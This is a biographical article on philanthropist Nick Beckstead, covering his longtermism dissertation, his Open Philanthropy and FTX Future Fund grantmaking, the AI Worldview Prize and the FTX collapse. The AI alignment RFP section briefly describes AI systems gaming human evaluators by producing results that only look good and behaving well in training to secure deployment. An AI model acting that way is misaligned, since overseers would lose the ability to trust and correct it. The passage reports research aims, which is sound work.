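# Nick Beckstead: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and AI policy

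## Who is Nick Beckstead, and what did he do at Open Philanthropy?

Nick Beckstead (born 1985) is an American philosopher, grantmaker and AI policy advocate. From 2014 to 2021 he worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He then ran the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's foundation, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. He is now chief executive of the Secure AI Project, an organisation he co-founded that campaigns for laws on the most advanced AI models.

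Beckstead's career developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its usual starting point is an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in the early 1970s. Most people would ruin a good suit to save a child drowning in a pond, and Singer argued that the duty is no weaker when the child is dying on another continent. Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and critic of the movement, recounts in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) how a group of Oxford philosophers in the 2000s added the question of which charities achieve the most with a given donation.

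Beckstead read Singer while studying mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then went to Rutgers University for a doctorate, intending to work on general standards of good reasoning. Around 2009, as he recalled to Robert Wiblin in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), he read a biography of Paul Farmer, who founded the health charity Partners in Health, and resolved to live closer to his values. He became an early member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and co-founded its first American chapter at Rutgers. He pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. He was also a founding trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and stayed on the board of that charity, later called Effective Ventures,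 until August 2023. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he had directed research at Giving What We Can, spent a summer at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and just become a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The dissertation

Beckstead finished his doctorate in May 2013 with a defence of what people now call longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live in it. As Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, laid it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

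1. Humanity, or some valuable successor to it, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is astronomically great.
3. Some things that people could do now would improve the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. Therefore, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for that course, which he called the world's development trajectory.

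For the second step, Beckstead divided history into long periods, such as centuries or millennia, and made four assumptions about them. A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one. The value a period adds to history mostly does not depend on what happens in other periods. That value also does not depend on when the period occurs, so future people count as much as present ones. Finally, an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. N equally good periods, each worth v, are therefore worth N × v in total, and an action that raises the chance of having them by p adds p × N × v. Beckstead considered an increase of one in a million large enough for his purposes. A billion years contain ten million centuries, so raising the chance of getting them by one in a million has the same expected value as securing ten centuries.

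*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* argues that trillions of people are still to come even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammalian species.

Much of the dissertation concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Beckstead took the concept from Bostrom and thought reducing such risks was potentially the most attractive target, since people can do it while knowing very little about what the far future will be like. He also saw smaller changes in trajectory as possible targets. His example was the framing of the US Constitution, whose effects persisted because later generations found it hard to undo, and he thought better education or better moral values might have similar effects.

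The main philosophical opposition comes from person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. If a happy future never comes about, there is nobody for whom that is bad. Beckstead replied to Wiblin that, by the same reasoning, preventing a future full of terrible lives would be worthless, because nobody would exist to benefit, and few people accept that. He added that if miserable future lives count as bad but happy ones count for nothing, then saving the world seems able to do harm but no good, at least as far as future people are concerned. A second difficulty is that his simplest assumptions lead to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, beats any chance of a finitely good one. He found that rejecting fanaticism contradicts other principles that look obvious, admitted that he had no solution,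 and advised using the inconsistent principles "tastefully". This is a real gap in an argument that multiplies small probabilities by enormous values. He wrote in the introduction that "I don't have great confidence in my thesis", and claimed only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

Oxford University Press published a shorter version of Beckstead's dissertation as a book chapter in 2019. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists the chapter among his publications. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill named the dissertation as a precedent for their own argument, which they said holds on a much broader set of views.

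Most public criticism has focused on a few sentences about where to save lives. Beckstead reasoned that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects on later generations, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. He had therefore come to find it more plausible that, "other things being equal", rescuing somebody in a rich country matters substantially more than rescuing somebody in a poor one. Torres argued in an earlier essay that one could use these lines to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. Some people inside the movement were also uneasy, and one called for strong norms against arguments that would move resources away from the worst off.

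His defenders replied that he was comparing indirect effects, not ranking the lives themselves, and that other things are far from equal because saving a life costs orders of magnitude less in a poor country. They also pointed out that as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to global poverty charities. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answered one of these defenders, Avital Balwit, at length and noted that she worked at Bostrom's institute. Because his claim applies only when other things are equal, it does not imply that donors should turn from poor countries to rich ones. The deeper complaint still stands, because his reasoning lets the importance of saving someone depend partly on how productive that person's economy is. In the Current Affairs interview, Torres separately criticizes effective altruism as a whole for working within existing systems and giving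 almost no serious thought to why some countries are poor, including the role of colonialism.

### Choosing what to fund

Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, after almost two years at the Future of Humanity Institute. A program officer at Open Philanthropy looks for promising work in a field, investigates it, recommends a grant and tracks how the grantee uses the money. Beckstead led the creation of the programmes in scientific research and effective altruism, and later oversaw a substantial part of the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks, including grants in machine learning.

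The fullest account of how he worked is the 2017 interview, though it is a friendly one. Wiblin's employer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Wiblin introduced Beckstead as "in a sense" his boss. Beckstead was then dividing his time between biology grants, which he worked on with scientific advisers and his colleague Claire Zabel, and grants to effective altruist groups. The science programme's biggest bets so far were Target Malaria, which researches the use of gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) to eliminate malaria; an investment in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods; and a grant for brain imaging techniques at Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. He would not call any of them a success, and nearly all the grants he had recommended were less than eighteen months old.

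His inquiry into alternatives to animal products best shows his method. He and a scientific consultant spent perhaps a couple of hundred hours on it. They talked to several of the main people in the field, listed the companies and existing philanthropic funding, looked at comparable industries such as tissue engineering, and tried to estimate the lowest price at which anyone could grow meat from cells. The figure was still too high, and the scientists with no stake in the field were very sceptical, so Open Philanthropy backed plant-based products instead. Some effective altruists objected that a funder should take long shots when the potential benefit is this large. Beckstead replied that a funder should then look for the best long shots, not one whose early signs were all discouraging, but he also said that the doubts of people he respected had made him somewhat less sure.

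Part of Beckstead's work at Open Philanthropy was to think about how to divide money among causes when one gives some probability to several ethical frameworks. This was very different from his dissertation, in which he had given suffering on factory farms lower priority because ending it would do little to shape the far future.

Beckstead compared global catastrophic risks by how likely each was to derail civilisation, how much money and talent it already attracted, and how much anyone could do about it. He ranked advanced AI and engineered pandemics highest. Over the years he had become more favourable to narrow work on particular dangers, relative to broad aims such as faster economic growth or better institutions, partly because the broad aims already have plenty of backers. He told Wiblin that he had once waited for better-informed people to produce a "secret argument" that AI mattered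 less than it seemed to, but he never heard one.

He distinguished two dangers from AI. A system might pursue goals its designers never intended, or it might do exactly what its users want and so concentrate power in the wrong hands. He thought effective altruists had focused on the technical side and neglected the politics, especially what arrangement companies and states could all accept once someone had built a very powerful system. He wanted more effective altruists to take jobs in the US government. In 2017 he considered transformative AI within a couple of decades a possibility worth preparing for, though it was not his main guess. He also tentatively leaned towards thinking faster progress was better overall, since powerful AI might remove other threats.

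### The EA Funds

Beckstead also managed two smaller funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. They were two of the four EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism launched in February 2017 so that donors could pool their gifts and let an expert choose the recipients. The plan was for him to make grants that he liked but could not make through Open Philanthropy. There were few such grants, because Open Philanthropy's spending in the same fields grew faster than he had expected.

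In early 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund still held 95% of the money it had received, having made one grant of about $14,000. The Community Fund held 71%, having made one grant of about $83,000. By July the Long-Term Future Fund had more than $1 million and the Community Fund nearly $600,000, while the managers of the other two funds had paid out $1.5 million and $750,000 that spring. Donors complained on the movement's online forum that the cash was earning nothing and that no one could tell them when it would be granted. They also noted that the funds' web pages advertised a record of backing new organisations, whereas Beckstead had written in April that he would mostly support ones he already knew.

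He replied that he lacked the time to vet small new projects properly, and that a weak one could persist and keep better ones from taking its place. He could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where the sums were larger. By late July he had recommended grants that would use up both funds, and he agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable. He had told the Centre in April that he was interested in stepping down. The Centre said it regretted not being more open, and began looking for successors. Beckstead's explanation is believable, and his time may well have been better spent at Open Philanthropy, but he in effect conceded the donors' point that the two funds were his lowest priority.

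### AI safety grants and the 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's published write-ups name Beckstead as investigator on several AI safety grants. By far the largest sum went to Redwood Research, then a new institution, to which Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9,420,000 for general support. The stated reason was Redwood's research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and reliably try to do what the designers intended. Open Philanthropy also recommended $175,000 for Daniel Dewey, formerly its program officer for AI risk, to summarise existing alignment research and look into possible projects, so that junior researchers could see how to contribute. Another $100,000 went to the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation, which Open Philanthropy expected to use the money mainly for a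 call for technical research proposals. The write-ups, which the grantees reviewed before publication, give a sentence or two of justification each. They describe what Open Philanthropy hoped the grants would achieve but don't report the results.

Near the end of his time at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead helped run such a call for proposals himself. His colleague Asya Bergal posted it to the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021 as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, with Beckstead as a co-author of every part. Bergal and Beckstead wrote the problem statement in *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* and warned that it might not represent the organisation's views. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people can, and feared that such systems might acquire undesirable objectives and keep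 power in ways nobody intended.

They worried mainly about large neural networks that developers train with rewards from human evaluators. Some behaviour may be too complex for people to judge, and a system with a good model of its evaluators might learn to produce results that only look good. Even a system trained with good feedback might competently pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar conditions. A system with bad objectives might also behave well throughout training to make its deployment more likely.

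Beckstead and Bergal invited projects in four directions:

- measuring these risks and forecasting how they grow as systems improve;
- finding ways for people to give good feedback on tasks that are hard to evaluate;
- interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a neural network;
- making systems truthful, so that they avoid stating falsehoods, and honest, so that they report what they believe.

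Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. They had to describe their planned steps in two to five pages and explain how a good result would help to avert the failures above. The reviewers promised to examine that link critically. Successful applicants had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end.

The deadline fell in January 2022, after Beckstead had left, so other people chose the recipients. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives the total as $14,459,002, awarded in April 2022, though another version of the page gives $15,700,072. Most of the listed recipients are university researchers, including David Bau at Northeastern for interpretability and Samuel Bowman at New York University for work on human feedback.

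Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in November 2021 to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist. In Current Affairs, Torres gives his earlier job at the trading firm Jane Street as an example of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job to donate the income.

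## What did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and how did its AI prize work?

Beckstead's new grantmaking programme, the Future Fund, opened to the public at the end of February 2022. The Future Fund (2022) announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made major contributions. Beckstead's team at the launch was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. Avital Balwit, who had defended Beckstead's dissertation against Torres, joined by the summer.

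The fund's areas of interest included AI, pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. When a reader asked why its mission mentioned only humanity, the team replied that animals mattered too, but that it thought humanity's trajectory was the main thing it could influence to benefit both. This reasoning is close to that of Beckstead's dissertation.

The team's main goal for 2022 was to learn how to give away very large sums. Investigating grants one at a time, as Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy, takes a lot of staff time per dollar, so the new fund would test methods that might let a small staff give away far more money.

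### Open call, regranting and staff-led grants

The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March. Anyone could apply, and the team published a long list of projects it wanted people to start. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%.

Regranting means giving outside individuals a budget from which they recommend or make grants on a funder's behalf. The fund began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. Another group could recommend grants through a quick form but had no budget. The fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random to compare them. It paid regrantors based on the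 volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started.

Beckstead's staff identified the remaining grants themselves, much as he had done in his previous job. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of the first four months. The AI shares in the last column are calculated from its rounded figures.

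| Route | Grants and investments | Total | AI grants | AI total | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million | 7% |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million | 19% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million | 15% |

The team was most enthusiastic about regranting. It would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant, which the fund approved within 24 hours. The student turned down a law firm and went into biosecurity policy. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The fund kept regrantors' names private. Some readers thought a public list would have exposed them to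 flattery and manipulation, though one of these readers admitted that secrecy risked nepotism and weak accountability.

The open call disappointed the team. It took about twice as long as planned, and staff spent much of that time debating borderline cases. Beckstead had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the field. He had also asked for projects that could start small and grow very large, but received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars straight away. One reader objected, rightly it seems, that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to devise a project, so the call was a poor test of whether such founders existed.

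The team reached all these verdicts itself, when the grants were at most a few months old. A more systematic review was planned for October.

### The AI grants

AI received 29% of the grants but 15% of the money, because many of its grants were small. Effective altruism received $34 million, and protection against biological and other catastrophes received $30 million. The AI share is probably an underestimate, since some of the money for effective altruism also helped people working on AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, received $2 million for projects that included running LessWrong, where researchers discuss AI alignment. Outsiders with their own budgets put about a third of their money into AI, five times the share that staff did in their own grants.

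The largest AI-related grants with a named recipient were these:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model, as part of work on supervising AI by checking its reasoning process |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1,500,000 | Research on alignment theory in the mathematics department |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | Three years' work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers |
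| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn people's underlying values through interaction |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models combined with reinforcement learning might deceive or manipulate people |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and testing whether this helps non-experts to judge them |
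| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research, outreach and policy work on existential risk and AI |

In its update, the team did not name the recipient of the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million. The fund also gave more than twenty university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety. FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic was a commercial investment, separate from these grants.

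The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Kahn (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* gives a figure of over $190 million, but this covers the whole FTX Foundation, which also had climate and community programmes. Both totals include promised grants that were never paid. For example, Kahn reported that the fund had offered $7.5 million to the statistics website Our World in Data, whose trustees turned it down after checking the donor.

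The two largest grants went to organisations Beckstead had ties to. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes its own grants, received $15 million, and its website listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, on whose board Beckstead sat, received $13.9 million. Together the two grants made up more than a fifth of the money awarded by June. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gives a higher figure for Longview, $17.9 million. Most likely, $15 million was one grant and TIME added up everything Longview received. Beckstead's team had also put $900,000 into a blogging prize it ran with Longview, which may account for part of the difference.

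### The AI Worldview Prize

The team also wanted to test prizes. On 23 September 2022 Beckstead announced awards of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the team's views on AI. Entrants had three months. He said that the fund's interest in AI depended on very difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough, and that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", it deserved even more money, or it was basically right but the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem.

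He then stated what he believed, and how far an entrant would have to move him to win $500,000:

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

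According to a footnote, these probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his team or its funders. They were subjective, meaning the odds at which he would be equally willing to bet for or against an outcome. One commenter pointed out that nobody could collect on a bet that AGI would kill everyone. Beckstead replied that he meant roughly the odds that an observer outside the world would consider fair.

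He defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Clarifying the second part, he told a commenter that AI would not count as AGI if a person used it to design a virus that wiped out humanity, but probably would if it formed the plan itself and carried it out without human direction. He also counted a future as catastrophic if it achieved less than a hundredth of what humanity could have achieved, even if it was pleasant by present standards.

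The largest award, $1.5 million, was for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on any of the questions, and $200,000 for one that became the standard critique of its position. Even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind, the three most useful entries would receive $50,000 each and at least three others $15,000 each.

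A company called Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to check the fund's fairness. They would read a selection of the most popular entries and could recommend prizes that the fund had not given. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions and described them as a "lay jury". If they thought somebody deserved $1.5 million and the fund disagreed, the rules guaranteed that person only $200,000.

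### Beckstead's reasons and what his numbers imply

Beckstead based his view of the danger from AGI mainly on a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, in which Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. Beckstead found most of these estimates reasonable, but thought the resulting probability of catastrophe was perhaps somewhat low.

Beckstead combined several considerations to estimate when AGI would arrive. He had long believed that computers would eventually be able to do whatever brains do. He started from a general statistical model in which researchers might succeed in any year, the chance of success is unknown, and every year of failure lowers one's estimate of it. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had used such a model to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Beckstead expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some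 decades but was less confident about later ones, so he thought AGI was somewhat more likely to arrive in the earlier decades. He was extremely unsure how much computation AGI would need. His range ran from the amount a human brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than the whole of evolution, with each tenfold step equally likely. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such a short timeline had persuaded him.

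The result was a probability that declined slowly over the century, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end and a long tail after 2100. He did not publish the arithmetic, but his figures are consistent. Suppose that the probability of AGI arriving in a particular year falls in a straight line from late 2022 to 2100, ends at half its initial value and adds up to 60%. It must then begin at about 1.04% a year and end at about 0.52%. Multiplying the number of years by the average for those years gives:

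- by 2043: 20.3 years × 0.967% ≈ 20%
- by 2070: 47.3 years × 0.877% ≈ 41%
- by 2100: 77.3 years × 0.776% ≈ 60%

The first result matches the 20% that he gave separately. The second lets us calculate a figure he did not state. The probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and then leads to catastrophe is 41% × 15%, or about 6%. This excludes AGI that arrives later and the danger that a few people use AGI to seize power, which the fund described as a separate problem. With his timeline unchanged, the thresholds of 7% and 35% correspond to overall risks of about 3% and 15%.

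According to the commenter Greg Colbourn, Carlsmith had originally put the same risk at about 5%, which fits Beckstead's remark that the figure was slightly low. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%. Much of their remaining disagreement was about timing, since Carlsmith put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 65%.

### Objections to the prize

The Future Fund's announcement drew more than a hundred comments, many of which answered Beckstead's request for reasons the contest might fail.

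A common complaint was that the fund would judge whether its own mind had been changed. Guy Raveh thought it strange to offer so much money for persuading one person when an argument could aim to convince many. David Thorstad, a philosopher, asked for judges who were less worried about AI than the typical effective altruist. The announcement had already explained that the fund wanted to learn whether its own decisions were right, so its own probabilities were the ones that mattered, and that the superforecasters were included for entrants who doubted its impartiality.

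That answer did not help people who could not tell what would persuade Beckstead. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, had begun an essay arguing that the risk was higher, but did not know whether it addressed their actual disagreements. Beckstead directed him to Carlsmith's premises. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a harder problem, asking why a sceptical expert would spend weeks on a new review if earlier ones had made no difference. Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review the reports Beckstead relied on, and several had been very critical. One economist put the chance of the explosive growth that Davidson considered possible at about zero. Davidson replied that he had answered every review, and that some of the critics had objected to the precision of his estimates without calling them too high or too low. His reply is fair for those critics, but it does not explain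 why the others had not changed Beckstead's mind.

Commenters also worried about paying people to disagree. Jay Bailey warned that sums like these could bias entrants' beliefs, and advised them to write down their probabilities before reading the fund's. Pablo argued that confirming an estimate is valuable too, because a funder who is surer of its views can sensibly spend more now. Beckstead called this reasonable, but said that a prize for confirming the fund's estimates would be hard to explain simply, and that seeing the best opposing arguments would do the most to make his views more robust. People who agreed with him could compete for the $200,000 reference prize, which was less than a seventh of the top prize for dissent.

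The thresholds caused a more technical dispute. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted the fund to pay in proportion to how far each entry moved its views, since two entries that each moved them halfway to a threshold might both go unrewarded. The rules did allow partial credit in that case, at the fund's discretion. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that large changes are worth disproportionately more. If a funder that divides its money equally between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI becomes 1% more confident in one of them, it moves 1% of its budget and spends that money about 1% better. A change of 10% moves ten times as much money and improves its use ten times as much, so the benefit is about a hundred times greater. Sempere accepted that big changes might be much more valuable, but thought it safer to reward information than changes of mind.

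Michael Dickens made the most damaging criticism, which was that an entrant could not win one of the large prizes by proving that the fund was working on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, a possibility Beckstead himself had raised. Those prizes depended on three probabilities. Dickens added that the same was true of arguments about cost. Showing that the alignment problem would take ten times as much money to solve would reduce the value of each dollar as much as showing that the risk was 1.5% rather than 15%, and would probably be easier. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that he had begun with something the fund could explain and judge cleanly. This was a sensible way to run a first contest, but it left one of his three reasons for doubt largely untested.

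### What became of the entries

Several substantial essays appeared within weeks, including Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and one by Steven Byrnes on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs, both listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. Then FTX collapsed and the team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid and that he was very sad about the disruption to contestants. Entries still kept coming, and the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) page shows one dated 18 December, more than a month after the resignation.

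On 21 November Open Philanthropy (2022) promised its own contest so that this work would not go to waste, and accepted anything published since the day Beckstead announced his. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest in March 2023 with six prizes totalling $225,000, much less than the Future Fund had offered for a single essay. It kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and catastrophe after AGI by 2070, but defined AGI slightly differently, as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. It dropped the thresholds, and an essay could win by clarifying a concept or showing what further research would be useful. The organisers also promised to screen every entry, which the Future Fund had refused to do.

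The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff. Thorstad again asked for outside judges, and the organisers again answered that they wanted to improve their own thinking, which an outsider could not easily represent. The panellists' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Beckstead had offered $500,000 to be persuaded of a probability at either of those thresholds, and people at his former employer already held such views.

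Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 submissions:

| Prize | Winner | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | "AGI and the EMH", on whether financial markets expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" |
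| $37,500 | David Wheaton | "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | "AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors" |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe" |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | "'Dissolving' AI Risk" |

At least two of these grew out of Beckstead's contest. Bates's essay had appeared on the EA Forum in October 2022 as an entry for the Future Fund's prize. A commenter called zdgroff had looked for collaborators on a study of reference classes on the day Beckstead announced the prize. Most of the winners argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than many effective altruists feared. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. He did not report how much any judge's probabilities had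 changed.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. It had begun in June 2022, three months before Beckstead announced his prize.

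## What had Beckstead been told about Bankman-Fried, and what followed the collapse?

FTX held cryptocurrency and cash for its customers. It secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, spend those deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, FTX could not pay, and more than $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

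Beckstead resigned from the Future Fund on 10 November, the day before the filing, along with Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. Their joint statement said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it, and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. They told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, gave them an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could. Readers commenting on the statement soon asked what people in the movement had known about Bankman-Fried since 2018.

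### The warnings of 2018

Bankman-Fried had started Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes, and almost all the early staff came from the movement. In March 2023 TIME published an investigation of what followed, based on interviews with seven people and on documents and emails from the period. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Early executives also believed that Bankman-Fried had agreed to hold 40% of the firm and had then registered himself as its sole owner.

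In April 2018 four executives met with Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

According to four people who knew of the discussions, Mac Aulay and others warned Beckstead, MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead then worked, in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The warnings were reportedly about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, a pattern of unethical behaviour, the broken promise about ownership and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. TIME's sources also said Beckstead and MacAskill heard repeatedly that he had refused to adopt standard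 business practices and that colleagues had caught him lying.

There is less evidence about Beckstead than about MacAskill. TIME had seen emails about MacAskill's reaction and described a tense phone call between him and Mac Aulay, but it did not describe any particular conversation with Beckstead. One senior member of the movement said MacAskill and Beckstead both had "significant amounts of evidence that Sam was not ethically good", but this person had heard about the warnings only afterwards. None of the people who raised concerns said they had warned of specific crimes or foreseen a fraud of this size. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, the year Bankman-Fried launched FTX. Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an outside investigation was under way.

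Some separate evidence suggests that the complaints reached the movement's institutions. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) cited one person with knowledge of the discussions, who said that the Centre's trustees had considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices in 2018 and taken no action. Beckstead was on the board, though Semafor did not report which trustees took part. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019.

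MacAskill (2024) gave a milder account in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He wrote that he had heard about the dispute only after it happened, and that the people who left had called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return. He did not mention complaints about honesty. A critic who compared the two accounts in the forum post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* noted that MacAskill had apparently never denied hearing ethical complaints.

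### Should the warnings have kept him from the job?

The answer depends on whether Beckstead is accused of knowing about the fraud, ignoring evidence about Bankman-Fried's character, or taking the money without demanding stronger checks.

There is no published evidence that Beckstead knew about the fraud. Effective Ventures, on whose boards he sat, commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced in December 2023 that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees, was aware of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who worked on the investigation, confirmed this and pointed to Bankman-Fried's trial, where three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried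 had known.

Effective Ventures published no further details, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of what people had told the investigators, so the question of the warnings remained unanswered. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from one of the Effective Ventures boards in 2023, later called for an external investigation with public results. She believed some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person.

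If TIME's sources are right, Beckstead had good reason in 2018 to distrust Bankman-Fried's character. But by the time he took the job in November 2021, the case against Bankman-Fried looked weaker to many people, including some who had made it. Those who left Alameda had expected it to fail, MacAskill recalled, but it and FTX had become very successful and attracted leading investors. The investor most closely involved in the dispute had reduced his stake but kept investing. During 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, worked as regrantors, accepted a grant or congratulated Beckstead on his new job. One former employee wrote that the gloomy predictions had seemed "comprehensively proven false" and that he had "conceded epistemic defeat".

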